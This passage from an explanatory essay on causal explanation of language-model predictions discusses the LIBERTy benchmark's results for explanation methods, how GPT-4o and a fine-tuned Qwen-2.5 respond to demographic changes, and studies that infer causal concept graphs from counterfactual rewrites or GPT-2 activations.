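The effect on the model under study is its output for the new text minus its output for the old one. Toker and colleagues calculated this effect for about 3,200 pairs of texts, which also included interviews about violence at work and descriptions of symptoms. They tested explanations of five models. The first score below is the distance between the estimated effect and the correct one. The second is how often the method correctly ranks the effects of two changes. Guessing should score about 0.5 on the second.

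| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a similar text, judged by a model trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Compare with a text that has similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Compare with a similar text, judged by a general-purpose model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal representation (symptom texts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

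They also tested how ConceptShap, which assigns Shapley values to concepts, ranks concepts overall. In each of the two examples they print, only one of ConceptShap's top three concepts was among the three with the largest effects. This is direct evidence against reading a ranking by Shapley values as a ranking by effect, even when the effect is on the model's output.

The poor result for rewriting is more surprising, because rewriting had beaten the comparison methods on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which is what CEBaB rewards. The benchmarks also measure different effects. Changing only the words that reveal an applicant's gender measures an effect like the clerk's 4 points for a changed income field. *LIBERTy* also changes the applicant's education and experience, as a real raise would change an applicant's debt. A method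 can be right about one effect and wrong about the other, so interpreting a benchmark score requires knowing which kind of intervention was used.

Toker and colleagues know the process that generated the texts, so they can also compare effects on a model's output with effects on the target. Each number below is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers.

| Change, in the workplace violence data | Effect on the target | Effect on a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 | Effect on GPT-4o |
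|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Qwen-2.5, a small language model trained on these data, came fairly close to the target. GPT-4o, which was not trained on them, responded much less to gender and age than the simulated risk of violence did. Toker and colleagues think its developers may have deliberately reduced its sensitivity to demographic features. Even a perfect explanation of GPT-4o would therefore misrepresent what puts nurses at risk in this simulation.

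The symptom data show the difference even more clearly. In these data, the disease causes the symptoms, so adding or removing a headache has no effect on the disease. But adding or removing it changed GPT-4o's predictions by 0.37 and Qwen-2.5's by 0.43.

*LIBERTy* uses synthetic texts and invented causal graphs, which are plausible but not meant to describe real hiring or illness. Still, if an explanation method fails when the correct answers are known, there is little reason to trust it when they are unknown.

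### Combining edits with discovery

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use edited texts as data for a discovery algorithm. They ask a language model to classify texts, such as descriptions of symptoms, and to name the concepts that distinguish the classes. For each text, the model also labels which classes each concept supports. For instance, a headache might support both migraine and sinusitis.

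The model then rewrites each text several times, changing one concept each time. To weaken the evidence for migraine, it might remove a remark that light makes a headache worse. The researchers keep a rewritten text only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. If a rewrite fails, the model tries up to five more times. Finally, a discovery algorithm that allows loops infers a graph from the texts' labels, under the rule that the prediction cannot affect any concept.

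This rule is less safe than it was for photographs. A bird's wing exists before the network processes the photograph, but here the same language model produces both the concept labels and the prediction. It may predict "migraine" from the text as a whole and then label the headache as evidence for migraine. The graph would show an arrow from headache to prediction even if the headache had not affected the prediction. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues check that the causes in their graphs predict each variable better than other sets of concepts do, but a good predictor need not be a cause. A more direct test would be to rewrite the text so that only the headache changes, and measure how often the prediction changes.

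Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, do test their graphs by intervention. They extract concepts from the internal activity of GPT-2 Medium, a small, older language model, and learn a graph of how they depend on one another. They then intervene on concepts chosen with the help of the graph and measure the downstream effects. These choices scored 5.65 on their scale, compared with 2.48 for choices made without a graph and 1.03 for random choices. This is good evidence that the graph helps find influential concepts, but it does not show that each arrow is correct.

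### Where experiments on the model are not enough

Causal discovery can still be useful when nobody can edit one concept in an image without changing others. Changing the shape of a bird's wing also changes the bird's outline and perhaps its pattern, and adding fluid to a chest X-ray requires realistically showing everything else the fluid would alter. A graph inferred from existing images may then be the best available evidence about what the model uses, provided the labels include the right features. It may also be all that an auditor can get from a company that releases its model's predictions but does not let outsiders run the model.

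A graph can also help an analyst decide which experiments to run. With hundreds of possible concepts, the analyst could start by editing those with an arrow or possible arrow into the prediction. A double-headed arrow, like the one at the rectangle, is a reason to look for a concept missing from the list.

Experiments on a model also cannot show how the features affect one another. The clerk at the bank can change the income field repeatedly without learning whether people who get a raise pay off their debts. Toker and colleagues could calculate how a change of gender would alter an applicant's education because they had written the equations. For real applicants, that part of the graph has to come from prior knowledge, experiments on people or causal discovery. A discovery algorithm needs data about the applicants, not the model's predictions, and can make the same errors as it does with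 any other data about the world.
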